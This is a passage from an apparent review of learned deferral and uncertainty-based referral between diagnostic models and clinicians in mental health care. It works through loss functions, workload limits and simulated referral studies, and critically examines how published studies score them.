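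Even a perfect clinician cannot raise team accuracy above 88%, because 120 of the model's 200 errors are among the patients the service did not refer. Half of this eight-point gain over the model alone comes from having a perfect clinician see any 200 patients. If the service chose the 200 at random, the model would get 640 of the remaining 800 right, and team accuracy would be 84%.

The model's accuracy on retained cases is 85% in every row of the table, so a study that reports only this figure cannot show whether referral helped. Some studies also report a score for all patients, but they assume the clinician's accuracy instead of measuring it. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) calculates its overall score as if every referred patient received the correct diagnosis, as in the top row.

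A clinician's average accuracy is not enough to fill in the table either. Someone who is right about 80% of all patients may be right about far fewer of the 200 who were hard for the model, if the same things make them hard for people. The break-even point also varies with the task. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), a model judged whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. It was 97.8% accurate on the images it kept and 57.7% on those it referred, so people only had to beat 57.7% on the referred images to improve the result.

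### When can a clinician do better?

If all errors count equally and referral is free, the best rule is to refer a patient whenever the clinician's chance of being right about her is higher than the model's. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) writes this as

$$\text{refer if}\quad \Pr(h = y \mid x) > \max_{k}\, \Pr(y = k \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the information about the patient, $y$ is the true diagnosis and $h$ is the clinician's.

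If the clinician has only the information in $x$ and the model's probabilities are correct, this condition cannot hold. Suppose a clinician reads the woman's nine answers and says "depressed" 70% of the time. His chance of being right is $0.48 \times 0.7 + 0.52 \times 0.3$, or 49%. The best he can do is always say "not depressed", which is right 52% of the time, the same as the model. To do better, he must either learn something that is not in her answers or know that the model's probabilities are wrong for patients like her.

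The clinician's advantage over the model usually changes as the service refers more people, so the service also needs to choose a referral rate. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) plots team accuracy against the share of cases the model keeps. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose the service refers another 200, on whom the model is 75% accurate and the clinician 70%. If the clinician was 75% accurate on the first 200, team accuracy falls from 83% to 82%, even though the model's accuracy rises to 88% on the 600 patients it keeps.

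### Learned deferral

Learned deferral uses past cases to predict where the clinician will do better than the model. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018 to make joint decisions more accurate and fairer. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag published a training method that approaches the best possible rule as data accumulate.

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, set out the general form. For each past patient, every available decision-maker $j$ has a cost $c_j$, which is the harm of any error plus a fee for consulting that decision-maker. The loss for a patient is the cost of whichever one the system chose:

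$$\ell = \sum_j c_j \,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the system chose } j\}$$

This loss is awkward to train on, because it jumps when the choice changes and stays flat everywhere else. Engineers therefore minimize a smooth substitute. The network gives each decision-maker a share $q_j$, with the shares adding up to 1, and the substitute loss is

$$\sum_j (C - c_j)\,(-\log q_j)$$

where $C$ is the highest possible cost. The weight $C - c_j$ is larger for a cheaper decision-maker, so training shifts the shares towards whoever did well on similar patients. The table shows the weights if an error costs 1, consulting the clinician costs 0.1 and using the model is free.

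| Who was right about a past patient | Weight on the model | Weight on the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Only the model | 1.1 | 0 |
| Only the clinician | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 |

Over many similar patients, the clinician gets more of the cases than the model if his accuracy exceeds the model's by more than 10 percentage points. This is the right rule when the penalty for using his time is 0.1.

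Montreuil and colleagues prove that a system that fully minimizes the substitute loss also makes the best decisions. The guarantee is loose when training doesn't reach that minimum. If the substitute loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the average penalty for the system's decisions can still be up to 0.21 above the lowest possible, on a scale where one error has a penalty of 1.

Getting the training data is harder, because the service must know both the clinician's decision and the correct one for each past patient. In mental health records, the recorded diagnosis is usually the clinician's own. If engineers treat it as the correct answer, the clinician will always appear to be right, and the system will learn to refer everyone whose case justifies the fee. Fixing this requires a second, independent diagnosis for many patients. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that a system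 can learn to choose well among several experts with far fewer expert answers during training, but its experts can be language models as well as people, and someone still has to establish the correct answers.

When clinicians' decisions are missing, Liu and colleagues note that engineers can assume a constant cost of referral instead. They train a network that can give either a diagnosis or the answer "refer", with the loss

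$$-\log q_{\text{correct diagnosis}} - \beta \log q_{\text{refer}}$$

This formula does not depend on whether the clinician would be right. A network that minimized it perfectly would refer every patient whose most likely diagnosis had a probability below $\beta$. This is Chow's rule with equal error costs and a referral cost of $1-\beta$. The network could outperform an ordinary threshold only by estimating the probabilities better.

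### Deciding what information to buy

Most versions of learned deferral treat the clinician's information as fixed, but Montreuil and colleagues let the system choose both who decides a case and what additional information, or "advice", that person receives. The system makes both choices before it sees the advice, and each source of advice has a fee.

For the woman with the thyroid condition, the options might be a clinician who reads her answers, the same clinician with a blood test as well, or a clinician who has an hour to interview her. Extra information is worth buying if it reduces the expected cost of errors by more than its fee. Suppose a clinician would be wrong about such patients 40% of the time from the answers alone and 25% of the time with the blood test. If an error costs 1, the test is worth buying at any fee below 0.15. The test may also change which clinician is the better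 choice, because one who does worse than a colleague from the answers alone may do better when both have the test result.

The system estimates each option's error rate by comparing it with a reference. The reference is a decision-maker who works without advice and whose record on every past case is known. In one of the paper's examples, the reference is wrong 20% of the time. Another option is wrong in 10% of the cases that the reference gets right and in 60% of those it gets wrong, so its overall error rate is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6$, or 20%. Cases without the paid advice are still useful under this method because they help to estimate how often the reference fails.

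The method's average cost was only slightly lower than that of an existing one: 0.576 against 0.584 for checking factual claims, and 0.253 against 0.258 for detecting payment fraud. Montreuil and colleagues measured these costs on the same development data they had used to choose some of the settings. All the "experts" were computer programs, which can judge every past case at almost no expense. A mental health service would need each clinician to judge every patient in the training data unaided, and to make further judgments using at least some of the blood tests and interviews.

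### Learned deferral against a simple threshold

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared learned deferral with uncertainty quantification. Their models detected glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. The dataset had 101,442 images, of which about 3% showed glaucoma. They used 70% for training, 20% for choosing settings and 10% for testing, so the test set had roughly 300 images with glaucoma.

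The study compared two learned methods with five ways of setting a threshold on uncertainty. One threshold used the plain probability from a single network. The other four used the variance of ten predictions from a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG or a Bayesian neural network. The last two estimate a range of plausible values for the network's weights. All seven methods used the same type of network. The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on the images each method did not refer. This accuracy should rise with the referral rate if a method refers the images it would have got wrong.

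As the referral rate rose, both learned methods improved at first but then deteriorated, one from a rate of about 15% and the other from about 40%. Their referral rates were also hard to control, because changing the rate meant retraining the model with a different cost, and slight changes in the cost caused large changes in the rate. The two-stage method, which Liu and colleagues designed, mostly referred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.

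The plain probability, SWAG and the Bayesian network improved steadily as they referred more images, but Monte Carlo dropout became steadily worse. Thresholds were also difficult to use in practice because the networks were overconfident. Most uncertainty values were close to zero, so a small change in the threshold could refer every image.

Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the test images or added noise. On noisy images, the two-stage method got worse at every referral rate because it was referring images it would have classified correctly. SWAG gave the best results. On photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, none of the models classified well enough for a test of referral to make sense.

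These results support trying a simple threshold first, but they are weak evidence against learned deferral in general. The study covered one eye disease and two learned methods, and it had no data on clinicians. Neither method's loss included clinicians' errors, so the study could not test the main advantage of learned deferral, which is that it can account for where clinicians do well.

The bias towards referring glaucoma images may also be less harmful than the scores make it look. Without referral, the two-stage method found 44% of the glaucoma cases, so it would miss about 168 of 300. If it referred 250 of the 300 and missed 40 of the other 50, its sensitivity on retained images would fall to 20%. But if clinicians diagnosed the referred patients correctly, the service would miss 40 people instead of 168. The bias would still waste appointments on patients the model had already identified,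 and a service would need to know about it before planning its staffing.

Liu and colleagues had earlier reported better results for the same two-stage method, measured by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are right. To reach a score of 0.90 in detecting heart attacks from discharge summaries, the method referred 49% of patients, almost the same as the 51% referred by a threshold on disagreement within an ensemble of 50 networks. The two-stage method was more useful for identifying patients with other illnesses from insurance records. The networks often agreed on a wrong answer there, so a threshold on disagreement could not find those errors. The two-stage method raised the score from 0.70 to 0.82 by referring 49% of patients. But Liu and colleagues had removed patients from the larger group until roughly half of each dataset had the condition. With 3%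 positive, as in the glaucoma data, a network has far fewer positive cases from which to learn when to refer.

Conformal prediction offers another way to avoid training a referral system. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses prediction sets to divide cases between a model and several experts. When the error level is very strict, nearly every case goes to an expert and accuracy approaches that of the best expert, while at a very loose level it approaches that of the model. At a range of levels in between, the model and experts together were more accurate than the model or the best expert alone. For one type of prediction set, however, referrals rose again at loose levels because many sets were empty, and each empty set sent the case to the most accurate expert. Loosening the error level to save clinicians' time could therefore increase their workload.

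### Limits on clinicians' time

A threshold doesn't limit how many patients the service refers. If the model becomes less certain after a change to the questionnaire, or if more people fill it in after the holidays, the number of referrals rises while the number of appointments stays the same. The service can instead refer a fixed share of cases, such as the 10% the model is least certain about. In the wildlife study, people checked 1% of images, or about 50 from each memory card of 5,000. At about 20 cards a month, this took at most 3 hours, compared with about 302 hours for checking every image.

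The service still has to decide how to rank the patients. If there are only two appointments for the five patients in the first table, ranking by closeness to 50% sends the patients at 48% and 60% to the clinician. Ranking by the expected harm from the best automatic prediction instead sends those at 9% and 20%.

The period over which a workload limit applies also matters. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a limit for each expert within each batch of cases, such as those from one working day, because work that is balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day. A clinician with ten free appointments on each of 20 working days can see 200 patients a month, but if 30 referrals arrive on Monday, 20 of them have to wait.

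Referring a fixed share of patients each day has drawbacks. On a quiet day, the clinician sees patients about whom the model was nearly certain, and on a busy day, the service does not refer some patients it would have referred the day before. Some models are instead trained to refer a typical share. Qiang and colleagues add a penalty if the model's average confidence falls below a target, which keeps the model from avoiding errors by referring nearly everyone. The number of referrals still depends on the threshold and on which patients come in.

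*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of a referral depend on how many cases are already waiting for an expert. Suppose that a referral costs 0.5 when nobody is waiting and another 0.01 for each person in the queue. With 30 people waiting, it costs 0.8, and the referral band in the depression example shrinks from 5–50% to 8–20%. With 41 or more, the service should refer nobody. This rule minimizes the total cost, but it can refer one patient and not another with identical answers because the queue was longer when the second one came.

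In the same set-up, the system receives the correct answer only for cases it refers, and only after the expert has dealt with them. Most mental health services similarly find out whether the model was wrong about the patients they refer, but rarely about those they don't refer. A service that updates its rule using only referred cases cannot detect a group of patients for whom the model makes confident but wrong predictions. Sending clinicians a small random sample of unreferred cases would help, though this would also use up appointments.

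### Waiting for more information

A service can also postpone the decision. It could ask the woman at 48% to fill in the questionnaire again in two weeks. Suppose her probability would then be either 90% or 6%, with equal chances. At 90%, the service would answer "depressed", with an expected loss of 0.1. At 6%, it would refer her, with a loss of 0.5. The average is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for referring her now. Waiting is better if the harm from two more weeks without treatment is less than 0.2 on average, or less than about 0.42 if she is depressed.

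The benefit of waiting depends on how much the new answers would change the prediction. If her thyroid condition is still causing poor sleep and tiredness in two weeks, she may give the same answers and get 48% again, and the service will have gained nothing from the delay. For a patient who reports suicidal thoughts, the harm from waiting could easily outweigh anything the service might learn.

Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a language model to follow a conversation between a patient and medical staff and, at regular points, either name a diagnosis or choose "defer". Here, "defer" means waiting for more of the conversation, not handing the case to someone. The staff remain in charge, and the model takes no part in the conversation.

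Such a model is hard to train because a recorded conversation comes with a final diagnosis but no indication of when it first became clear. Ge and colleagues estimated that point by having a model diagnose each conversation from longer and longer portions. They looked for the earliest point after which its diagnoses stayed reliably correct, ignoring the opening exchanges, where a correct answer would mostly be luck. They then trained the final model with separate rewards for committing to a correct diagnosis early, getting the first diagnosis right, and staying right afterwards. They penalized the model for never giving a diagnosis, so that it could not wait forever, but penalized a wrong diagnosis more heavily.

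The model's first diagnosis was right 76.7% of the time in 60 simulated emergency calls and 51.2% of the time in recorded history-taking examinations. After committing to a diagnosis, it was wrong at 16.4% of the later points in the calls and 48.3% in the examinations. Those were the lowest error rates among the methods compared, but a clinician in the examinations would have seen a wrong suggestion, or none, nearly half the time. The training data for emergency calls were synthetic, and the history-taking test had only 69 conversations.

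Neither dataset concerned mental health, but Ge and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues that detects depression from part of a dialogue. The method learns both what to predict and when, weighing accuracy against delay, but it does not revise its first prediction. A diagnosis of depression can look different after another hour of conversation or another month, so a model used for this purpose would also need to revise its prediction and alert the clinician when it does.

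## Simulated referral on recorded patient data

A service can test a referral rule without involving clinicians or patients by applying it to data from past patients whose diagnosis or outcome was recorded. These simulations need few resources and let researchers compare every possible referral rate. Much of the evidence on referral in mental health care comes from them.

### How researchers draw a referral curve

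The model first makes a prediction for every patient in a test set, which contains only patients whose records were not used in training. The researchers rank these patients from most to least uncertain, set aside the top 5%, and calculate the model's accuracy on the rest. They repeat this for 10%, 15% and so on, then plot accuracy on the retained cases against the referral rate to produce a referral curve. Many papers instead report a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate on retained cases against the share of cases retained.

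A rising curve is hard to interpret without comparing it with random and ideal referral. Random referral gives a flat line, because accuracy on the remaining patients stays the same on average. Ideal referral removes every wrongly classified patient first, which gives the highest accuracy that referral could produce. No service could do this, because it requires knowing the correct answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model classified 80% of all patients correctly, and about 85% of those left after the service referred the 200 least certain. Random referral would have left accuracy at 80% on average, and ideal referral would have raised it to 100%, because the model made exactly 200 errors. Referral by uncertainty therefore achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement.

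Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), a study of cervical screening, calculates the area under a risk-coverage curve as the average error rate on retained cases over all levels of coverage, from a single case to the full set. A smaller area is better, and random referral gives an area equal to the model's overall error rate.

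This number mixes the model's accuracy with the quality of its uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) cites evidence that the equivalent area for accuracy favours models that are already accurate when they decide every case. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of patients and its uncertainty estimates are unrelated to its errors, so its area is 0.10. Another model is wrong about 20%, but it refers so many of its errors early that its area falls to 0.12. The first model gets the better score even though referral doesn't lower its error rate. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring each method on its gain over random referral. Its tests include essays, letters and social media posts that may show depression or anxiety.

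### Dementia transcripts and a perfect clinician

Popat and Ive drew referral curves for the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. They used 474 transcripts of 256 people describing a drawing of a household scene, and 255 of the transcripts came from people with the disease. Their best model was a deep ensemble built on RoBERTa, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. It classified 82.9% of all the transcripts correctly.

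Each transcript had only one label, so the data could not be used to estimate how often clinicians make mistakes. Popat and Ive therefore assumed that the clinician would be right about every referred case, and they scored the model only on the cases it kept. Including the referred cases would have raised the score for any referral rule, even one that chose patients at random.

The model's accuracy on the transcripts it retained rose as it referred more transcripts. With 10% referred, accuracy was about 86%, more than 3 points higher than with none referred. With over half referred, it was roughly 95%.

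The model misclassified about 81 of the 474 transcripts. If referral raised accuracy on the remaining transcripts by exactly 3 points, the 47 referred as least certain included about 21 errors and 26 correct predictions. If all 47 had been errors, accuracy would have risen to 92%, so the uncertainty estimates achieved about a third of the possible gain. About 60 errors remained in the transcripts that no clinician would have checked. Since the model was right about 26 of the 47 referred transcripts, a clinician would have to classify more than 55% of them correctly for referral to reduce the total number of errors.

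Popat and Ive stress that their model exceeded the best earlier accuracy on this task, 88.1%, after referring somewhere between 15% and 20% of the transcripts. But the earlier model was scored on every case in its test, while the new figure excludes the cases with the most uncertain predictions. Over all patients, their model and the clinician together would match the earlier model only if the clinician also classified 88.1% of the referred cases correctly. The comparison therefore holds if clinicians make no mistakes, but may not if they do.

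The results for single networks are a better argument for measuring uncertainty. The networks in the RoBERTa ensemble differed only in their random starting points, yet their accuracies ranged from 79.3% to 84.2%. In three of the ensembles that Popat and Ive tested, the networks disagreed about the diagnosis for more than 40% of the transcripts. A service that used only one such network would give some people a diagnosis that depended on the network's random starting point.

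The curves become unreliable at high referral rates. Some fell as the referral rate approached 100%, partly because so few cases were left. With 95% of the transcripts referred, 24 remain, and a single error lowers accuracy by 4 points. The curves also depend on the choice of measure. For the RoBERTa ensemble, one measure of how well the model ranked people by their probability of disease dropped sharply above a referral rate of 50%, although accuracy was about 95%. Popat and Ive attribute the drop to the near absence of false alarms among the remaining cases, which this measure relies on.

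### Hospital notes and a fallible clinician

Popat and Ive's second dataset let them stop assuming that the clinician is always right. It contained 813 discharge summaries from 473 patients at a Boston hospital, and 222 of the summaries were labelled as showing depression. At least two teams, each with a junior doctor and a clinical researcher, had read every summary independently, and they disagreed on about one in ten.

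Popat and Ive took the majority opinion as the correct answer. They simulated a clinician who gave the minority opinion whenever the teams disagreed and the correct answer otherwise. This clinician was right about 90% of the time, the lowest accuracy possible given the labels. The model, an ensemble of a simpler type of network, was about equally accurate.

The referral curve for the retained summaries rose, as it had for dementia. But the curve was flat when Popat and Ive scored the whole dataset, using the simulated clinician's answers for the referred summaries, so referring the model's least certain cases did not improve overall accuracy.

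Equal overall accuracy does not fully explain the flat curve. The model must have done worse than its average on the summaries it referred, since its accuracy rose on those it retained. If it was right about only 70% of the referred summaries, for instance, a clinician who was right about 90% of them would have raised the total. The flat curve implies that the simulated clinician did about as badly on them as the model did. Apparently, the model was uncertain about many of the same summaries that had divided the experts.

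The simulated clinician is too pessimistic in one way, because a real specialist would sometimes side with the majority, and too optimistic in another, because it never makes a mistake on a summary that the teams agreed about. A larger problem is that the teams had only the written summary. In practice, a clinician who received one of these patients could talk to her, and the simulation leaves out anything she might say. It tests whether a second reader of the same document helps, and the theory of referral would predict a flat curve in that case.

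Popat and Ive then tried a rule that accounts for the clinician's weaknesses. It subtracts the disagreement between the teams from the model's uncertainty and refers the summaries with the highest result. If one team in three disagreed with the others, the disagreement is 1/3. If two summaries have the same model uncertainty, the rule refers the one on which the teams agreed.

Referring up to 20% of summaries under this rule improved the F1 score by 5.5%, which Popat and Ive compare with 3% for a rule based on model uncertainty alone. However, the 5.5% is for the whole dataset, including the clinician's answers, while the 3% is for the retained summaries only. The simpler rule gained almost nothing on the whole dataset, so a consistent comparison would favour the new rule even more.

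However, the new rule used information that no service would have. It relied on the teams' actual disagreement about each summary. The simulated clinician was wrong on exactly the summaries the teams disagreed about, so the rule could avoid referring them. A real service would have to predict disagreement from the text. Popat and Ive had only 73 summaries with disagreement, which they judged too few to train a model that makes reliable estimates. The 5.5% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the gain a service could expect.

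The rule also leaves the most disputed cases to the model. Popat and Ive acknowledge that when experts disagree about a case, a model may be certain only because its method of judging is cruder. They suggest that a service could add the two kinds of uncertainty instead of subtracting one from the other, so that disputed cases go to a clinician. Many psychiatrists would probably prefer that, but it would lower the score in this simulation because the simulated clinician gets every disputed case wrong.

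### Forecasts of remission in psychosis

Van Opstal and colleagues simulated referral for a forecast, using data from OPTiMiSE, a drug trial at 27 sites in Europe and Israel. Patients with a first episode of psychosis took the antipsychotic amisulpride for four weeks, and 371 of the 446 who started this phase completed it. Those not in remission could enter a six-week second phase, in which they either stayed on amisulpride or switched to olanzapine. Only 72 patients completed the second phase.

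The model makes several predictions for each patient using Monte Carlo dropout. Rules then combine the predicted probability of remission with a best-case and a worst-case value and assign one of the seven grades described earlier. If the predictions vary widely, a probability of 100% can fall as low as 60%. Van Opstal and colleagues compared four policies, in which a clinician uses every forecast, ignores those graded "unsure", ignores all three grades containing that word, or uses only the two "definite" grades.

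The table shows how often the forecasts were right under each policy, with the share of patients who received a forecast in brackets.

| Forecast and data used | Patients | Every forecast | Without "unsure" | Without all three unsure grades | "Definite" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4, from the start of treatment | 371 | 65% | 70% (88%) | 86% (48%) | 97% (15%) |
| Week 4, adding week 1 | 371 | 69% | 73% (90%) | 87% (53%) | 97% (18%) |
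| Week 10, from the start of treatment | 72 | 52% | 56% (91%) | 73% (57%) | 90% (21%) |
| Week 10, adding week 1 | 72 | 57% | 62% (91%) | 81% (50%) | 94% (16%) |
| Week 10, adding weeks 1 and 4 | 72 | 61% | 67% (89%) | 86% (43%) | 95% (15%) |
| Week 10, adding weeks 1, 4 and 6 | 72 | 68% | 72% (91%) | 89% (48%) | 96% (18%) |
| Median | | 61% | 67% (90%) | 86% (48%) | 95% (16%) |

The figures rise in every row, which is encouraging, but van Opstal and colleagues go too far in concluding that clinicians can trust the "definite" grades with 95% confidence. In the four rows with 72 patients, the "definite" grades cover only about 11 to 15 people. Van Opstal and colleagues repeated the analysis 20 times, each time dividing the same patients differently into training and test groups, so the repetitions give little evidence of how the model would do with 72 other patients.

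They also tested the model on patients from each site after training it only on the other sites. For week-4 remission predicted from the start of treatment, the model's ranking of patients scored 0.66 in this test and 0.70 in an easier test where training included patients from the same sites (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The accuracies in the table come from the easier test. Van Opstal and colleagues had no data from outside the trial and say the model needs testing on such data.

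Remission was also common. Of the 371 patients who completed the first phase, 250 were in remission at week 4. Forecasting remission for everyone would have been right 67% of the time, about as often as the model was when it had to make a forecast for every patient. The high accuracy of the "definite" grades could come largely from patients who had a good chance of recovery anyway. Those forecasts might still reassure a patient, but correct forecasts that amisulpride will not work are the ones that could change treatment.

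In the top row, the first step of the improvement comes from ignoring the 12% of forecasts graded "unsure", which raises accuracy from 65% to 70%. If the omission alone caused this, the omitted forecasts were right only about 28% of the time, surprisingly far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The same calculation gives a figure below 50% in every row, even allowing for rounding. The first column may use the model's raw probabilities while the others use the adjusted grades, in which case some of the gain comes from the adjustment and not from withholding forecasts.

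The grades also may not reflect the model's uncertainty well. For week 10, the model gave forecasts outside the three unsure grades to 57% of patients when it had data only from the start of treatment, and to 48% when it had data up to week 6. The earlier forecasts were right 73% of the time and the later ones 89%. With 72 patients, the difference between 57% and 48% could be due to chance, but if the grades reflected uncertainty well, more patients should have received an unsure grade at the start.

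Nobody measured how accurate clinicians would have been for the patients left over. In the top row, the 52% of patients with an unsure grade would still need a forecast. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, psychiatrists predicted symptomatic remission with 52% accuracy. If clinicians did no better here, accuracy over all patients would be about 68%, compared with 65% for the model alone and 67% for forecasting remission every time. The 86% accuracy applies only to the other patients, who make up less than half of the total.

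### Speech recordings

Riad and colleagues tested selective prediction on a general population. They recruited 865 French adults through social media and held back 131 of them for testing. Participants made recordings with an app from Callyope, a company that employs some of the researchers, and filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety, insomnia and fatigue. The researchers used the model's highest output probability as the measure of its confidence.

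Riad and colleagues' model got the best of its ten results on the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-item questionnaire on which they counted a score of 10 or more as positive. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.28, which they describe as a great performance. But 42 of the 131 people in the test group were positive. If risk here means the error rate, as it usually does, a model that answered "no" for everybody would be wrong about 32% of the time at any level of coverage, for an area of 0.32. On the PHQ-9, only 19 of the 131 were above the cut-off, so the same model would have an area of about 0.15, while Riad and colleagues' model must have scored worse than its best result of 0.28.

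The model is still more useful than one that always answers "no", because it finds some of the people with depression. To help it do this, Riad and colleagues adjusted the balance of positive and negative examples in training, which tends to produce more false alarms. False alarms and missed cases count equally in the area, so a model scores worse for accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases, as screening requires. A low area is therefore weak evidence that a screening service would benefit from referral.

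It is also unclear why the uncertain cases would need a clinician. Riad and colleagues checked the model's predictions against each person's own questionnaire score, so a service could settle any uncertain case by asking the person to fill in the questionnaire, which takes a few minutes. Referral to a clinician would be worthwhile if the model were predicting a diagnosis, but they did not test that.

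### Facial videos

Conformal prediction can give symptom-score ranges that are too wide to use. Li and Zhou applied the method to two overlapping sets of facial videos, in which people read aloud or spoke freely to a computer. The models estimated scores on a newer version of the Beck inventory, where 0 to 13 indicates minimal depression, 14 to 19 mild, 20 to 28 moderate, and 29 to 63 severe.

At a target of 90%, the ranges contained the true score 91% to 95% of the time. They averaged 20 to 28 points wide, depending on the method, model and dataset. For one person with a true score of 14, the model's estimate of 16.6 was close, but the basic method gave a range from 2.6 to 30.6, which spans minimal to severe depression.

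Li and Zhou did not simulate referral, but their four published examples suggest what would happen if a service referred everyone whose range includes 14, the lowest score for mild depression. In these examples, the basic method sets the range at 14 points either side of the estimate, so the service would refer anyone with an estimate of 28 or lower. That covers all four people, including one with a true score of 2 and an estimate of 3.6. Li and Zhou's improved method adapts the range to the estimate. It narrows that person's range to between 0 and 11, so the service could retain that case, but it would still refer the other three.

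The fourth person had a true score of 43, which is severe. The model estimated 25.1, and the basic range ended at 39.1, below the true score. An error rate of 10% allows some misses, but they may occur mainly in particular groups. When Li and Zhou divided one dataset by severity, the basic method's ranges contained the true score for only 70% of the worst-served group with one model and 81% with the other. The improved method raised these figures to 90% and 84%. Both methods had only 30 or 50 videos for calibration, so by chance the true error rate could be well above the 10% target.

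### Posts on Reddit

Ruan and colleagues had more data for their evidential model, but none of it came from patients. They tested the model on Reddit posts that annotators had labelled for stress, suicidal thoughts or severity of depression. Its accuracy over all posts was 84%, 73% and 75% respectively.

Ruan and colleagues tested whether the model's uncertainty could identify its errors by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 means that referring by uncertainty is no better than referring at random, and 1 means that every wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than every correct one.

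| Method | Stress | Suicidal thoughts | Severity of depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.53–0.54 | 0.46–0.50 | 0.51–0.57 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.52–0.58 | 0.38–0.50 | 0.42–0.58 |
| Ordinary evidential model | 0.78 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Ruan and colleagues' model | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Each range in the table gives the results for the method with and without the extra readings of symptoms, emotions and patterns of thought. Most of the advantage appears to come from the evidential output, since the ordinary evidential model did nearly as well as the full one. As the evidential models retained fewer, more certain posts, their error rates on those posts fell.

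The poor results for ensembles are hard to reconcile with those of Popat and Ive, whose ensembles clearly beat random referral. On the stress data, the ensembles were good at ranking posts by how likely they were to show stress. With a ranking that good, most errors normally lie near 50%, so referring the posts closest to 50% should have worked well. The problem may be the measure of uncertainty that Ruan and colleagues used for the ensembles, for example if it captured only the spread between networks. Their comparison also left out the baseline that de Jong and colleagues recommend, the plain probability of a single network. It therefore supports evidential models over particular versions of dropout and ensembles, but doesn't show that they beat a simple threshold on that probability.

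The data may also make referral look easier than it would be in a clinic. In the severity data, annotators placed 73% of the posts in the lowest category, so a model that always chose this category would be almost as accurate as Ruan and colleagues' model. A model can be confident and correct about most of these posts and uncertain about the rest. One of the posts that the stress model was most certain about is a student's invitation to a survey on wellness in hospitals. Judging that post would not require a clinician, and a service whose patients have all asked for help would receive few cases like it.

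### Adding costs to the simulation

*R-GCRED* describes a depression screening model that combines referral with unequal penalties for errors. The model makes 30 predictions for each person using Monte Carlo dropout and withholds its recommendation if the variance of these predictions exceeds 0.025 or if it has too little evidence. For everyone else, it chooses the recommendation with the lowest expected penalty, counting a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. It withheld a recommendation in 8.7% of cases.

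This design is closer to a working service than a referral curve is, because the developers fix the thresholds and the referral rate follows from the model's predictions. But the model withholds a recommendation when its predictions disagree, not when they are close to 50%. If all 30 predictions for the woman with the thyroid condition were close to 48%, the model would still treat her as a positive case, because it gives missed cases more weight than false alarms. That may be reasonable for a screening test, where a positive result leads to an assessment, but it would be much less reasonable if the next step were medication.

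### Who is missing from the curves

Researchers usually remove difficult cases before they simulate referral. Popat and Ive left out transcripts from people with mild cognitive impairment, a condition between normal ageing and dementia, and from people with dementias other than Alzheimer's disease. This made the two groups easier to define but removed patients a memory clinic would find especially hard to classify. Van Opstal and colleagues could not use data from the 75 patients who dropped out during the first four weeks, although patients who stop attending may be the ones a psychiatrist most needs to see. Riad and colleagues recruited only people who reported no severe psychiatric disorder. A service cannot exclude these people, so its model's predictions may be uncertain more often than the simulations suggest, or wrong with high confidence for people unlike those in the training data.

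A rising accuracy curve also doesn't show which patients the model retains or how many ill patients it misses. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a study of images of the throat and digestive tract, reports sensitivity and specificity separately. In one test on digestive tract images, the model classified 68% of all images correctly, and 85% of the quarter it was most certain of. Specificity in that quarter rose from 85% to 98.5%, but sensitivity rose only from 46% to 61%. The model therefore still missed 39% of the abnormal images it retained, and most of the abnormal images were among the 75% referred to experts. In a depression service with the same pattern, clinicians would still have to assess most of the people who are ill, and the model would falsely reassure some of those it didn't refer.

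A service also has to choose a threshold before its patients arrive, while a curve shows how every threshold performs on people whose answers are already known. If researchers pick the best point on the curve, they will probably overestimate how well that threshold would work for new patients. They could avoid this by choosing the threshold on one group and reporting accuracy and the referral rate on another, preferably patients who came to the service later.

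Even a simulation that did all this would use answers from clinicians who did not know that a model had been uncertain. Only an experiment with clinicians can show whether knowing this changes their judgment. Referral may also change what happens to the patient. If an uncertain forecast had led a psychiatrist to see one of the OPTiMiSE patients sooner and change the treatment, that patient might have recovered by week 10. The trial recorded only what happened under the treatment the patient received, so no reanalysis of its data can count that recovery as a benefit of referral.

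## Clinicians and models judged on the same patients

Referral helps only if clinicians do better than the model on the referred patients, and Popat and Ive could only simulate the clinician. Other researchers have collected real clinicians' judgements and models' predictions for the same patients, then checked both against the patients' outcomes. But they compare the two over all patients, and none reports how accurate clinicians were on the patients the model was unsure about, so their results are only indirect evidence about referral.

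### Who will develop psychosis?

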